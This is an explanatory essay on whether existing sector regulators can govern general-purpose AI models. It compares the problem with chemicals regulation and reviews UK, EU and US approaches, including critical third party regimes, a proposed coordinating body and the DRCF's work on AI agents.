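# Can sector-based regulators govern general-purpose AI models?

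## General-purpose models, sector regulators and the comparison with chemicals

Most countries regulate business by field of activity. One public body licenses medicines, another supervises banks, and a third inspects workplaces. These are sector regulators, and each has few or no powers outside its own field. A general-purpose AI model is software that can do many kinds of task and that many firms build into their products. The same model may draft letters in a bank, summarise notes in a hospital and mark homework in a school, while the company that trained it works in none of these fields. Governments therefore have to decide whether their existing regulators can deal with such models and, if not, what to add.

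### Where a sector regulator's powers come from

A sector regulator gets its powers from a statute, which also specifies who must comply. In Britain, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 forbids anyone to carry on certain financial activities without authorisation or an exemption, so the Financial Conduct Authority deals mostly with authorised firms. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep their workplaces free of recognised hazards, so the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces the act, deals with employers. A company that trains AI models is also an employer, and OSHA can inspect its offices. But OSHA's authority over that company covers the safety of its own staff, not what its model does in another company's warehouse.

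Sector law still covers AI because it mostly applies to an activity, whatever tools a firm uses for it. Financial regulators told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, that existing laws generally apply whether or not a firm uses AI, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick (2025). A lender that discriminates breaks the same rule whether a clerk or a model turned the applicant down. Problems arise when the fault lies in a model that the lender bought and cannot fix.

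The alternative is horizontal law, which applies to a thing, such as a chemical or an AI model, wherever anyone uses it. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, compared the two approaches in 2023, when the EU was still drafting its AI Act and China was issuing separate rules for different kinds of algorithm. Its analysts concluded that neither approach works alone, because a single horizontal law cannot set specific requirements for every use, and many unconnected laws create confusion for firms and regulators. So in practice, the dispute is over what horizontal law, if any, to add to sector regulation.

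### What makes a model general-purpose

Until a few years ago, AI systems in regulated industries mostly did one job. To build a credit-scoring system, for example, a company would collect records of past loans and their outcomes, then train software to reproduce those outcomes. The builder and the lender often worked together, and both knew what the system was for. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that regulators developed their methods around such systems in hiring, credit, housing and public benefits.

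General-purpose models are trained differently, through self-supervision. For a language model, the developer hides random words in an enormous body of text and trains the model to fill in the blanks. The text itself supplies the answers, so nobody has to label them. During training, the model forms an internal representation of words that can also be used for tasks it wasn't trained to do. Another firm can then adapt the model with further training, called fine-tuning. This doesn't require the firm to know how the developer built the model, or the developer to know what the firm will use it for.

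The EU's AI Act, in a definition that Wang and colleagues quote, mentions self-supervision but defines a general-purpose model by what it can do. Such a model shows "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be built into many products. One model may screen job applicants, write stories for children, draft legal documents and produce computer code. These uses raise concerns that have little in common. A screening tool may discriminate, a legal draft may rely on invented cases, and code may contain security holes. Each problem falls under a different body of law, with its own experts.

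### From the developer to the person affected

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) gives the example of a customer service chatbot. One organisation provides the model and another hosts it. A third firm builds the chatbot, adding safety filters and the knowledge the job requires, and users then personalise it further. The firm that builds the chatbot sends text to the model and gets text back, often without seeing what happens in between.

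Leaving aside hosting, there are four parties. The developer trains the model and supplies it to others. The product maker adapts it and builds it into something for sale, such as an assistant that answers bank customers' questions. The deployer is the firm or public body that uses the product, here the bank. The person affected is a customer who asks about a mortgage and gets a wrong answer, and who had no part in choosing the model. One company can hold several of these roles, and several product makers may work on a model in turn. The labels vary. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls the product maker the "deployer" and the bank the "user", whereas under the AI Act the bank is the "deployer" and the developer of a system is its "provider".

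Regulation usually assumes that the firm under a duty knows the risks of its activity and can control them. Reed and colleagues describe an AI supply chain in which that knowledge is divided among firms. The developer knows the model's limits and some of the ways it fails, but not how people will use it. Product makers fit the model to the setting where harm occurs, though they are often smaller and less technically capable. The deployer understands that setting best but may not know about failures the developer has already found. Sometimes a supplier withholds such knowledge for commercial reasons, and sometimes nobody has it because the fault appears only when one firm's component is combined with another's.

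Assigning responsibility after harm occurs is not much easier. Wang and colleagues argue that once a product maker has fine-tuned a model and built it into a larger system, nobody can cleanly separate the product maker's work from the model developer's to see which caused the harm.

The real network is much more tangled than a line of four. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) searched public documents from November 2022 to October 2026 for links between organisations that make, supply, finance or use AI. They began with 36 large model providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, and ended with about 9,700 organisations. This figure is rough, because it drops to about 4,500 without the organisations that barely appear in the data, and private deals leave no public trace. Cen and colleagues call one organisation "upstream" of another if it supplies something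 that materially enables the other's work with AI, and they call the recipient "downstream". An upstream duty is therefore a legal duty on the maker of a model (or of a chemical) before others use it.

### Three forms of jurisdictional gap

A jurisdictional gap is a risk that no regulator can act on, or one that no regulator does act on. People on all sides of the argument use the word "gap", often with different meanings.

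Sometimes a power is missing because no regulator has legal authority over the risk. Suppose an American company in the early 1970s invented a solvent for a household cleaner. Federal agencies had some control over the production of pesticides, drugs and food additives, but none of them could insist on knowing the effects of an ordinary industrial chemical before production started. Markell (2010), in *An Overview of TSCA, its History and Key Underlying Assumptions*, quotes a Senate committee's complaint that under the laws on air, water, workplaces and consumer products, the government could impose restrictions only after manufacture had begun.

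A regulator's power is misplaced when it applies to someone who cannot fix the cause of a problem. For example, a US credit union (a member-owned lender) might buy loan-screening software that contains a general-purpose model, and the software might start rejecting sound applicants. The credit union could stop using the software but could not fix it. Its federal regulator, the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), can examine the credit union but, as of February 2025, could not examine the technology company that supplied the software. GAO found that credit unions were relying more and more on such companies for AI services, and had already recommended that Congress consider giving the NCUA the power to examine them.

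This gap applies to one regulator, not to American finance as a whole. According to *Government Accountability Office Report on AI and Financial Services*, a summary by the trade association America's Credit Unions, the main federal bank regulators can examine certain outside suppliers and require corrections, and most of the regulators GAO interviewed thought their authority was sufficient for now. It is less clear whether power over a bank's supplier would extend to the developer behind that supplier.

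A power is unused when a regulator has the right authority but lacks the information, staff or will to use it. For example, a British bank's chat assistant may depend on one outside AI company, so that customers lose the service whenever that company has a failure. British law lets the government designate such a supplier as a "critical third party", which brings it partly under financial regulation, and the Bank of England set out the obligations in November 2024. Yet in July 2026 Reed and colleagues wrote that the designation of major AI providers was still only expected by the end of the year. This is a mild case of an unused power, since less than two years is not long for a new regime, but it would become a clear one if the designations never came.

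The remedy depends on whether a power is missing, misplaced or unused. Legislation can create a missing power or extend a misplaced one to the right party. It does little when regulators have a power but don't use it, which may be because they lack money, expertise or nerve.

### Why compare models with chemicals

Legislators have faced a similar problem with industrial chemicals, which, like general-purpose models, end up with firms that the maker may never deal with. Methylene chloride is a solvent in paint strippers, glues, degreasers and spot removers for clothes. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed restricting it in *Methylene Chloride; Regulation under Section 6(a) of the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2023), which listed affected trades ranging from oil extraction and air transport to shoe repair and toy making. The EPA counted 85 documented deaths from the solvent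 between 1980 and 2018, most of them at work.

American law had not ignored it. An earlier document, EPA (2018), lists eleven federal statutes that bear on methylene chloride. These are some of them:

| Where the solvent is | Federal law | What regulators do under it |
|---|---|---|
| The air of a factory or workshop | Occupational Safety and Health Act | OSHA caps exposure at 25 parts per million, averaged over eight hours |
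| A tin of paint stripper at home | Federal Hazardous Substances Act | The Consumer Product Safety Commission requires warning labels and can ban some products |
| Cosmetics | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | The Food and Drug Administration bans it as an ingredient |
| Outdoor air | Clean Air Act | EPA sets emission standards, industry by industry |
| A river below a plant | Clean Water Act | EPA limits what industries discharge |
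| Tap water | Safe Drinking Water Act | EPA enforces a limit of 5 parts per billion |
| A lorry or a train | Hazardous Materials Transportation Act | The Secretary of Transportation sets shipping rules |

Each of these laws helps in its own setting, but OSHA's limit doesn't protect someone stripping a chair in a closed room at home, and the label on the tin doesn't clean the air in a workshop. None of them covers everything that a single person breathes, drinks and touches. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality had identified that weakness in a 1971 report, which Markell treats as the origin of the American reform. The council observed that most toxic substances turn up in air, water, soil, food and products at once, so an agency in charge of air or water alone has difficulty considering anyone's total exposure. Congress also complained that the existing laws mostly applied after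 the damage was done, and that the government knew very little about what the chemicals did, or even how many there were.

A bank regulator today is in a similar position. It may see a model fail in banks while a medical regulator sees the same model fail in hospitals, and the two regulators might not find out that the failures have the same cause. The developer has much of the information that would connect them.

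Congress's answer in 1976 was the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), a horizontal law that covers chemicals other statutes leave out. EPA administers it, and judges a chemical under its "conditions of use", meaning the circumstances in which people make, process, distribute, use or dispose of it, including those that one could reasonably foresee. The main dates are few:

- Up to the early 1970s, legislatures worked field by field. Congress passed the Clean Air Act in 1970 and the Clean Water Act in 1972, alongside laws on workplaces and consumer products. The European Community adopted a directive on medicines in 1965 and another on the labelling of dangerous substances in 1967.
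- In 1976 TSCA gave EPA authority to gather information on industrial chemicals, to require tests and to regulate production and use. Companies had to notify the agency before making a new chemical.
- In 2006 the EU adopted REACH, a regulation that makes manufacturers and importers register their substances and assess the risks.
- In 2016 Congress reformed TSCA. Auer, Kover and colleagues (2016), in *Toxic Substances*, an essay for an association of former EPA staff, had remarked shortly before that Congress had never revised the act, unlike most of the agency's other statutes.

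The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* supports the comparison with chemicals but names two limits: a minor tweak can change how safe a model is, and restrictions on systems that produce text raise questions of free expression that restrictions on industrial chemicals do not. How much such differences matter depends on the regulatory power in question, so the comparison needs to be tested separately for each power.

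### Four positions and four questions

Governments can rely on existing sector regulators, each dealing with AI in its own field. They can add a coordinating body that helps those regulators share information and agree on priorities but doesn't regulate firms itself. They can put upstream duties on the company that trains a model, which apply before anyone else uses it. Or they can create a residual authority, a legal power to act on risks that no more specific law covers.

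A government could adopt more than one of these, and many people who favour one would accept another as a supplement. They part on four questions of fact:

- Do existing powers leave real gaps? If most of the trouble comes from powers that regulators hold and do not use, the case for new law is much weaker.
- Can a maker assess uses it does not control? Upstream duties assume that it can, at least well enough to be worth the cost.
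- Can coordination close a gap without new powers? Shared information helps a regulator that has authority to act on it, and may be of little use to one that has none.
- Does a residual authority get used? A power that covers everything left over may still sit idle, or take so long to apply that the harm is done first.

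## The case for relying on existing sector regulators

The case for leaving general-purpose models to existing regulators starts from the claim that harm happens where models are used. A model can contribute to a ruinous loan or a missed tumour only after a bank or hospital gives it a task, feeds it data and decides how far to trust the answer. Wang and colleagues set out this argument at length and conclude that regulators should generally aim their rules at the uses and effects of AI rather than its technical design.

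Existing regulators already oversee most uses of general-purpose AI models. A financial regulator knows what records a lender keeps, what a sound decision looks like and how lenders tend to hide their mistakes. A new AI agency would have to learn all this for lending and every other field. Sector laws also apply to deployers whatever tools they use, so regulators can act before a legislature agrees on what counts as AI. In 1975, opponents of a chemicals law made a similar case for relying on existing regulators.

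The last step in the argument concerns the alternative, a law about models themselves. Such a law has to specify which models it covers and what their developers must do. Since a general-purpose model has no fixed use, the law has to rely on a measurable property of the model as a proxy, such as the computing power used to train it. If the proxy doesn't track any particular harm, the law will burden harmless models and miss dangerous ones. The case for relying on sector regulators depends heavily on this step, because if it fails, a government could simply add rules on models to the sector rules it already has.

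### What a law about models would have to measure

Wang and colleagues argue that horizontal law suits older, single-purpose AI better than general-purpose models. Systems for hiring, credit scoring and tenant screening all helped someone make a decision about a person, so they raised the same concerns about discrimination and unexplained refusals. One law could deal with those concerns in every sector. Colorado passed such a law in 2024, with requirements for developers of "high-risk" systems in many fields.

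The uses of general-purpose models share only technical features, mainly the model's size and the computing power behind it. A rule that covers both children's stories and computer code has to leave out the details that make either of them risky. Legislators like size and computing power because they are easy to define and check, but Wang and colleagues describe the resulting rules as "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

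Some proposals apply only to models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Such a rule would miss a model that produces misinformation but took little computing power to train, and it might cover a harmless climate model that needs enormous computing power. The threshold also goes out of date, because developers have matched leading models with far less computing power and simple changes after training can make a model much more capable.

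Firms may also design their products to fall outside the rules. Wang and colleagues give the example of European law on genetically modified crops, which targeted recombinant DNA. Seed producers instead used chemicals or radiation to cause random mutations. This gave them crops with the traits they wanted that the rules didn't cover, possibly with equal or greater risks to food safety and the environment.

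A threshold on computing power could still serve as a first filter to pick out models for closer study, even if it is a poor measure of harm. Wang and colleagues accept that regulators can easily verify computing power and apply the same limit to every firm. But the filter is useful only if the closer study can identify harms.

Evaluating a general-purpose model is harder than evaluating a single-purpose system. The builder of a credit-scoring system can test it on past loans held back from training and compare its predictions with what borrowers repaid. This test has a clear target and a limited range of inputs, and others can repeat it. A general-purpose model has no single task to test, so evaluators use benchmarks, sets of questions meant to measure abilities such as reasoning. These questions are often unlike the work people give the model, and the results can change with fine-tuning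 or the wording of the instructions. Wang and colleagues therefore criticise California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers to assess, before release, whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm. They argue that such an assessment leaves out the users, products and organisations that shape the harm.

Supporters of sector regulation doubt that one body could have all the expertise needed to govern general-purpose AI. Copyright lawyers have spent decades working out what counts as fair use, and officials who work on biological weapons control have their own treaties, inspections and attitude to risk. A single AI framework could leave both groups with little influence.

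Wang and colleagues nevertheless expect regulators to need new tools, and they accept rules on the technology itself as a last resort. Such a rule would have to meet three conditions: ordinary rules about conduct are impractical; the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits outweigh the costs. Their candidates include a requirement that image generators block fake sexual images of real people, and a rule for models that help someone create a pandemic.

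Even for pandemics, they look for controls outside the model. A person with a dangerous idea still needs biological materials, equipment and a laboratory, so governments can screen orders and license researchers. This extends the case for specialist regulators to a risk they seem poorly suited to handle. But this approach works only while the physical steps stay difficult, and Wang and colleagues warn that AI could find ways to make a weapon from materials nobody controls.

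### A bank that uses a model for loan decisions

Suppose a British bank pays for access to a general-purpose model and uses it to read loan applications. The model estimates each applicant's income, recommends a decision and drafts a short explanation. But it overestimates the income of people with irregular earnings, so the bank lends some of them more than they can repay.

British lenders must check that borrowers can afford their loans, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can enforce that rule without proving anything about the model. It can demand the bank's records, restrict its lending, fine it and order it to compensate customers. The bank can't pass the blame to its supplier. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) repeats that financial firms remain responsible for their suppliers, including "due diligence,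 risk management and contingency planning". In this case, the bank should have asked about the model's known weaknesses before buying it, monitored the resulting loans, and kept another way of handling applications in case the model failed.

Unlike the developer, the bank also has a defined task and years of loan records, so it can run old applications through the complete system, including its own instructions and data, and compare the recommendations with what borrowers repaid. This test is imperfect because rejected applicants have no repayments to compare, but unlike a general benchmark, it measures what the regulator cares about.

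Next, the bank might ask the developer for test results, warning before it changes or withdraws a version, prompt news of faults that other customers have found, help with investigations, and the right to an audit. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires a contract for a technology service that supports a critical function to give the financial firm and its regulator rights of access, inspection and audit. The bank thus passes its regulator's demands on to the developer, which has a reason to agree if it wants banks as customers.

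How much the bank gets depends on its bargaining power. Wang and colleagues note that the few developers at the top of the supply chain have immense market power. A large bank may be able to negotiate, while a small lender will probably have to accept standard terms. Many lenders buy from a product maker and have no contract with the developer, so any promise from the developer has to pass through two agreements.

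This matters for a large part of British finance. In a Bank of England and FCA survey of firms' use of AI, 53 percent of the systems classed as "high-materiality", meaning the most important ones, included AI from outside suppliers (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*).

### When a financial regulator can go directly to the supplier

Sector regulators usually deal only with firms in their own sector, but finance has an exception. If many banks depend on the same supplier, a failure there could disrupt them all, and no single bank can do much about that risk. Britain and the EU have therefore given financial regulators some direct authority over the most important suppliers.

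In Britain, the Treasury designates a supplier as a critical third party, usually on the regulators' recommendation, though it can act without one (HM Treasury, 2024). The Bank of England, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, then oversee the supplier together. They can gather information, assess whether the supplier would withstand and recover from disruption, and make and enforce rules for it, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. Designated suppliers must follow six fundamental rules, which Pinsent Masons compares to the high-level principles that bind financial firms in *Cloud provider designations 'bring UK critical third parties regime to life'*.

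The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered Oracle and the cloud computing businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The government expects the number to remain small.

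The EU acted before Britain. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) began to apply in January 2025, and that November three EU-level financial regulators named 19 technology suppliers as critical, which lets them supervise those suppliers directly, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025). To choose the suppliers, the regulators started from the registers that financial firms keep of their technology contracts. They can examine a supplier's governance, risk management and resilience, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered 'critical' tech providers to financial sector*. The total was still 19 when Britain made its first designations, according to Katten's *HM Treasury designates four critical third parties to the UK financial system*.

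Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the British list. National Technology News named eight companies on the European list, including IBM, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services, and none of the eight mainly trains models. Reed and colleagues had reported that Britain was expected to designate major AI providers by the end of 2026, but the November round did not include them.

Google, Microsoft and Amazon train their own AI models, so British regulators already oversee part of the business of three AI developers. But they oversee only the systemic services that these companies provide to the financial sector, and the government's July announcement is about cloud services and does not mention AI models.

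Designating OpenAI or Anthropic would help mainly with resilience, the focus of the British regime. If a supplier's service could fail and shut down customer support at ten banks, regulators can make the supplier prepare for it. But the model used by the bank in the example works every day and gives bad advice. To deal with that, Parliament would have to let financial regulators judge the quality of a supplier's product as well as its reliability. Medical, employment and education regulators might then want the same power over the same developer.

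### The British and American governments' positions

Britain has relied mainly on sector regulators since its 2023–24 framework, and the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, defended that choice on the BBC in December 2026. He argued that legislation would not simply make the dangers disappear (Corbett, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026). He also rejected mandatory independent checks before AI products are released, according to *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (EconoTimes, 2026). The same article lists the communications regulator Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office among the bodies that enforce rules in their own fields.

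Reynolds's main reason, unlike Wang and colleagues', concerns access to the most advanced models, which come from the United States and then, after a delay, from China. If a British law led to the loss of that access, "That would be counterproductive", Reynolds said, as quoted in *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026). This argument concerns the bargaining position of a country that imports its AI, and it would count equally against strict sector rules if developers disliked those enough to stay away.

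*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK and 11 percent in the EU. Britain had no general AI law, so something else must explain most of its 7 percent. The EU's AI Act and other differences between EU and British law might each explain some of the EU's additional four percentage points.

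The government's position is also less settled than Reynolds made it sound. In a September letter to a parliamentary committee, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October, Smith reports, ministers tabled a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models. A model's developer could count as a critical supplier if an energy company or a data centre used the model. Smith, who is critical of the clause, says it gives the government very broad discretion. As in finance, a supplier would come within the law through a regulated customer, but here the power would extend to the model itself.

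Some of the doubts come from a sector regulator. In July 2026 Sheldon Mills of the FCA called for a review of whether general-purpose models need regulating (Stanciuc, 2026, *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly*). He was concerned about their influence on people's decisions about money. Someone who asks a chatbot how to invest a pension may not be dealing with any authorised firm, in which case the FCA has no firm to question. In November a committee of MPs went further in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which called for new legislation, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

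The stated American position is firmer. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2026, recommends that Congress "should not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and should instead rely on "existing regulatory bodies with subject matter expertise" and industry-led standards.

The administration also wants Congress to bar states from regulating AI development, or from penalising a developer for "a third party's unlawful conduct" involving its model. States would keep their general laws on fraud and on protecting consumers and children, and could enforce them against developers as well as users. If a bank used a model in a way that broke a state lending law, the state could pursue the bank but not punish the developer for the bank's offence. Wang and colleagues do not go that far, writing that the difficulty of tracing responsibility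 does not mean developers "should be exempt from responsibility for downstream harms".

These are recommendations, and they are not purely sectoral. The White House also wants Congress to require that AI services reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm if minors are likely to use them. This duty would apply to a chatbot as an AI service, whatever the sector. The administration has also turned to voluntary commitments from developers. It announced a safety pact with leading companies in September 2026, but PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) points out that the pact leaves the companies to police themselves.

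### What a deployer can do about a faulty model

The main objection to relying on sector regulators is that they have power over deployers, who cannot change the model. The developer keeps the core components and decides which versions to release. A fine may persuade a bank to stop using a faulty model, but the fault will remain for other lenders and for firms in sectors that other regulators supervise.

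Defenders of sector regulation can reply that a deployer has more control than this suggests. The bank could rewrite the model's instructions or, if the developer allows it, fine-tune the model on its own loan records. It could send every applicant with irregular earnings to a member of staff. It could also let the model read payslips but leave the income calculation to ordinary software. Wang and colleagues describe how such adaptations can make the same model behave very differently on what looks like the same task. The EU's AI Act reflects this, since a deployer that substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose takes on the legal duties of a provider.

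If none of this works, the bank can stop using the model, since no lender has a right to a tool it can't use lawfully. If enough banks stop using it, the developer loses money and has a reason to fix the fault, even though no regulator has contacted it.

This reply is fairly strong in the loan example, because the fault shows up in the bank's own records, the bank has staff who understand lending, and the workaround is cheap. It is weaker when a fault is so rare that no single deployer sees enough cases to notice it, or when the deployer is a small firm without technical staff. Adapting a model can also cause new problems, because the effects are often unpredictable. A deployer's threat to switch providers means little if the few alternatives have the same weakness.

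The reply doesn't work at all where there is no regulated deployer. Someone using a model to plan a biological attack will not carry out due diligence on the supplier, and no sector regulator supervises that use. Wang and colleagues recognise this problem, so they allow rules on the technology itself for such risks.

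## The case for adding a coordinating body

Supporters of a coordinating body accept most of the case for sector regulators. Each regulator would keep its field and powers, while a central team would do the work that none of them can easily do alone. In the loan example, the FCA might discover that the model overestimates irregular earnings. Letting agents may be using the same model to check whether tenants can afford the rent, but the FCA doesn't supervise letting agents and has no reason to think of them. A central team that heard about the error could warn the officials who supervise letting agents.

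A coordinating body could help regulators that lack technical staff, and stop several regulators from giving the same firm conflicting instructions. The UK government's March 2023 white paper described an imaginary insurer that delayed launching an AI product because it couldn't work out how to comply with several regulators' rules. More than 130 organisations and individuals had responded to an earlier policy paper, and the government concluded from their responses that the system needed more central monitoring and coordination.

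### Five principles without a legal duty

The white paper gave existing regulators five principles to turn into guidance for their own sectors. AI systems should be safe, secure and reliable. The firms behind them should be suitably open about how they work and able to explain their decisions. The systems should treat people fairly, someone should be accountable for them, and people should be able to challenge a harmful AI decision. How much explanation is appropriate depends on the audience, so the engineer who designs a self-driving car needs a much fuller account of its decisions than a passenger does. The government rejected a new AI regulator because it thought one would cause confusion and probably conflict with the work of existing regulators.

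The principles had no legal force. They gave the public no new rights and regulators no new powers, and some regulators worried that they lacked a statutory basis for considering the principles at all. The government therefore expected to add a duty later requiring regulators to show "due regard" to the principles. In February 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology put this off. Its response to the white paper consultation, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), acknowledged that many respondents saw benefits in a duty but argued that the government needed flexibility while it was still building the system.

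The duty would have been modest, since a regulator could have considered a principle and decided that its field needed no action. The duty would also have bound regulators, not firms. It would have given the medicines regulator another reason to use its powers over the makers of medical devices, but no power over a developer that makes no devices.

### What the centre could ask of regulators and firms

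The government planned a set of "central functions" to support the principles. It would run them itself at first and might later hand them to an independent body. None of the functions included the power to compel regulators or firms, so the table shows what each could offer or ask for, as DSIT described them in 2024.

| Function | Who does it | What it means for a regulator | What it means for a firm |
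|---|---|---|---|
| Register of AI risks across the economy | A new risk team in DSIT | Can consult the register when setting priorities | No duty to report risks |
| Review of gaps in regulators' powers | DSIT, with other departments and regulators | Helps to identify powers it lacks | No new obligations |
| Support for skills | DSIT, with £10 million | Can use the money for research and shared tools | No new obligations |
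| Steering committee | Government and the main regulators | Exchanges knowledge with the others | No new obligations |
| Monitoring of the whole system | DSIT | Supplies data from its own work | May supply data and opinions |
| AI and Digital Hub, a pilot advice service | Four regulators working together | Gives joint advice | Can apply for advice before a launch |

In its first request to regulators, DSIT asked 13 of them, including those for schools, nuclear power and legal services, to publish their plans for AI by 30 April 2024. It also asked a product safety office inside the business department. The plans were supposed to cover the risks in each field, the regulator's current skills and its work for the next year, but DSIT left the form and substance to the regulators. Such a letter puts some pressure on regulators, because one that ignores it looks unprepared. The £10 million was probably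 a weaker inducement, since an equal split would have given each of the 14 bodies about £700,000.

In guidance on the principles, the UK government noted that these regulators were at different stages of considering AI risks, and it aimed the guidance partly at those that were just beginning. The case for a coordinating body is most convincing here, because a regulator that has the right powers but little expertise can draw on the body's expertise.

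The government also had a technical body, the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), which tests advanced models. It deals with developers directly, but DSIT stressed that it was not a regulator, and companies had agreed to give it access voluntarily. If it found a dangerous capability, it would discuss safeguards with the developer and work with the regulators.

### The government's concession on general-purpose models

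In the same 2024 response, DSIT still thought that, for most AI, regulators should focus on how people use a system, but it conceded that this approach had a weakness. A single flaw in a highly capable general-purpose model could cause harm across the economy, for example if the same hidden bias affected both healthcare and recruitment. DSIT wrote that such models "do not currently fit neatly within the remit of any one regulator".

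The problem DSIT described is mostly that regulators have more power over the companies that deploy AI models than over those that develop them. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and some other regulators could already enforce certain laws against developers. But many regulators struggled to do so, and the deployers they could deal with might be unable to identify or reduce the risks. DSIT gave the example of a fictional accountancy firm that buys a recruitment tool from a British supplier. The tool relies on a model that a foreign company trained on biased employment records, and it rejects a well-qualified applicant. When she brings a discrimination claim, the accountancy firm will probably be legally responsible, as will the tool's supplier in limited circumstances. The developer, whose model caused the problem, is unlikely to be affected.

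A better-informed equality regulator would still face this difficulty. DSIT therefore expected every country to eventually want binding rules for developers of general-purpose AI models. But it said the government would first have to find that existing safeguards were no longer adequate, that neither voluntary measures nor existing legal powers would deal with the risk, and that a targeted rule would reduce the risk without unduly harming innovation or competition. Under these conditions, a government could know about a gap for years without legislating.

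The concession is strong evidence because the government that made it was defending its reliance on existing regulators. It doesn't make coordination pointless, though, since most AI in use raises problems that a single regulator can deal with.

### The argument for a stronger centre

Some academics had expected trouble with general-purpose models nine months earlier. In *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, Roberts, Babuta and colleagues (2023) supported Britain's reliance on sector regulators in principle because it was flexible. Their example was regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out new products under a regulator's supervision. The FCA launched these for financial technology in 2015, and regulators in many countries have since copied them.

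Critics said the government had promised coordination without funding it or giving anyone the authority to require it. Regulators had moved at very different speeds. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had published a guide to auditing AI, while the equality regulator produced no guidance on AI between 2018 and 2021. The government's own commissioned research had found "significant readiness gaps", and public-sector salaries made it hard to hire specialists. If regulators then interpreted the five principles differently, companies could seek out the least demanding interpretation.

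Roberts and colleagues recommended that the government put the principles into law immediately, because regulators with different incentives would not cooperate in earnest without a legal requirement. They also wanted a timetable and a budget for the central functions. They thought this would give regulators "enhanced powers". That seems too hopeful if they meant the duty of due regard, which would have given regulators more reason to act without extending the list of firms they could act against.

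Roberts and colleagues also described what can happen to an advisory body without secure legal status. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation began with a mandate to advise the government, which had to consider its recommendations and reply publicly. The government also planned to make it independent by statute. By 2021 official descriptions of the centre had changed, and it mainly worked on projects with voluntary partners. Roberts and colleagues argue that this discouraged it from making unwelcome recommendations, and that partners could quietly ignore the ones it made. A coordinating body that depends on regulators' goodwill would have the same incentive to avoid awkward findings.

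Even so, they doubted that a well-funded centre could coordinate everyone affected by general-purpose AI. They treated such a centre as necessary but left open whether regulators would also need new rules for the technology.

### The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum

Roberts and colleagues wanted the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) to lead regulators' work on general-purpose models. The CMA, the ICO and the communications regulator Ofcom founded it in 2020, and the FCA joined the following year. The forum is voluntary and has no powers over firms, but its members keep their own. Two of them, the CMA and the ICO, already oversee firms in almost every sector through competition, consumer and data protection law.

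The forum looks ahead at new technologies, publishes papers on subjects such as auditing algorithms, and runs the advice service listed in the table. It welcomed the white paper's call for close coordination, but the government noted at the time that the forum was not designed to perform all the central functions. Its four members also do not include the regulators for medicines, workplaces, schools or equality.

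In autumn 2026 the DRCF turned to personal AI agents, such as Meta's Muse, which carry out tasks for their users. An agent that compares loans, reads its user's email and then borrows money raises questions for several regulators at once. At the end of October, the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) explained how existing law applies to these products. On 16 November the four regulators described their work and their expectations of firms in a letter to ministers (DRCF, 2026). They complained that companies' engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators", as Loosemore (2026) reports in *Latest Agentic Score*.

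A week later, one member, the FCA, addressed its own rules in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which contains expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that some agents may need the FCA's authorisation at launch and others later, as they change. The FCA was most concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions.

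The forum gave companies a common account of the law, and the FCA then explained the part it enforces. This should make it harder for a company to tell each regulator that the company's product is another regulator's responsibility. But if a company refuses to talk to the forum, only an individual regulator can compel it to act, and only within that regulator's field.

### The central functions after DSIT

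In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT, the department that had been building the central functions. According to the Cabinet Office fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AI strategy and the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, and a new AI Taskforce would drive the government's overall strategy. The expanded culture department took over online safety and telecoms. The fact sheet does not mention the risk register, the review of regulators' powers or the steering committee.

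Other AI work went to the business department. According to Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, it was unclear how much of all this work the AI minister would oversee. That November, the four regulators sent a letter about personal agents to the chancellor, the culture secretary, the business secretary and the AI minister.

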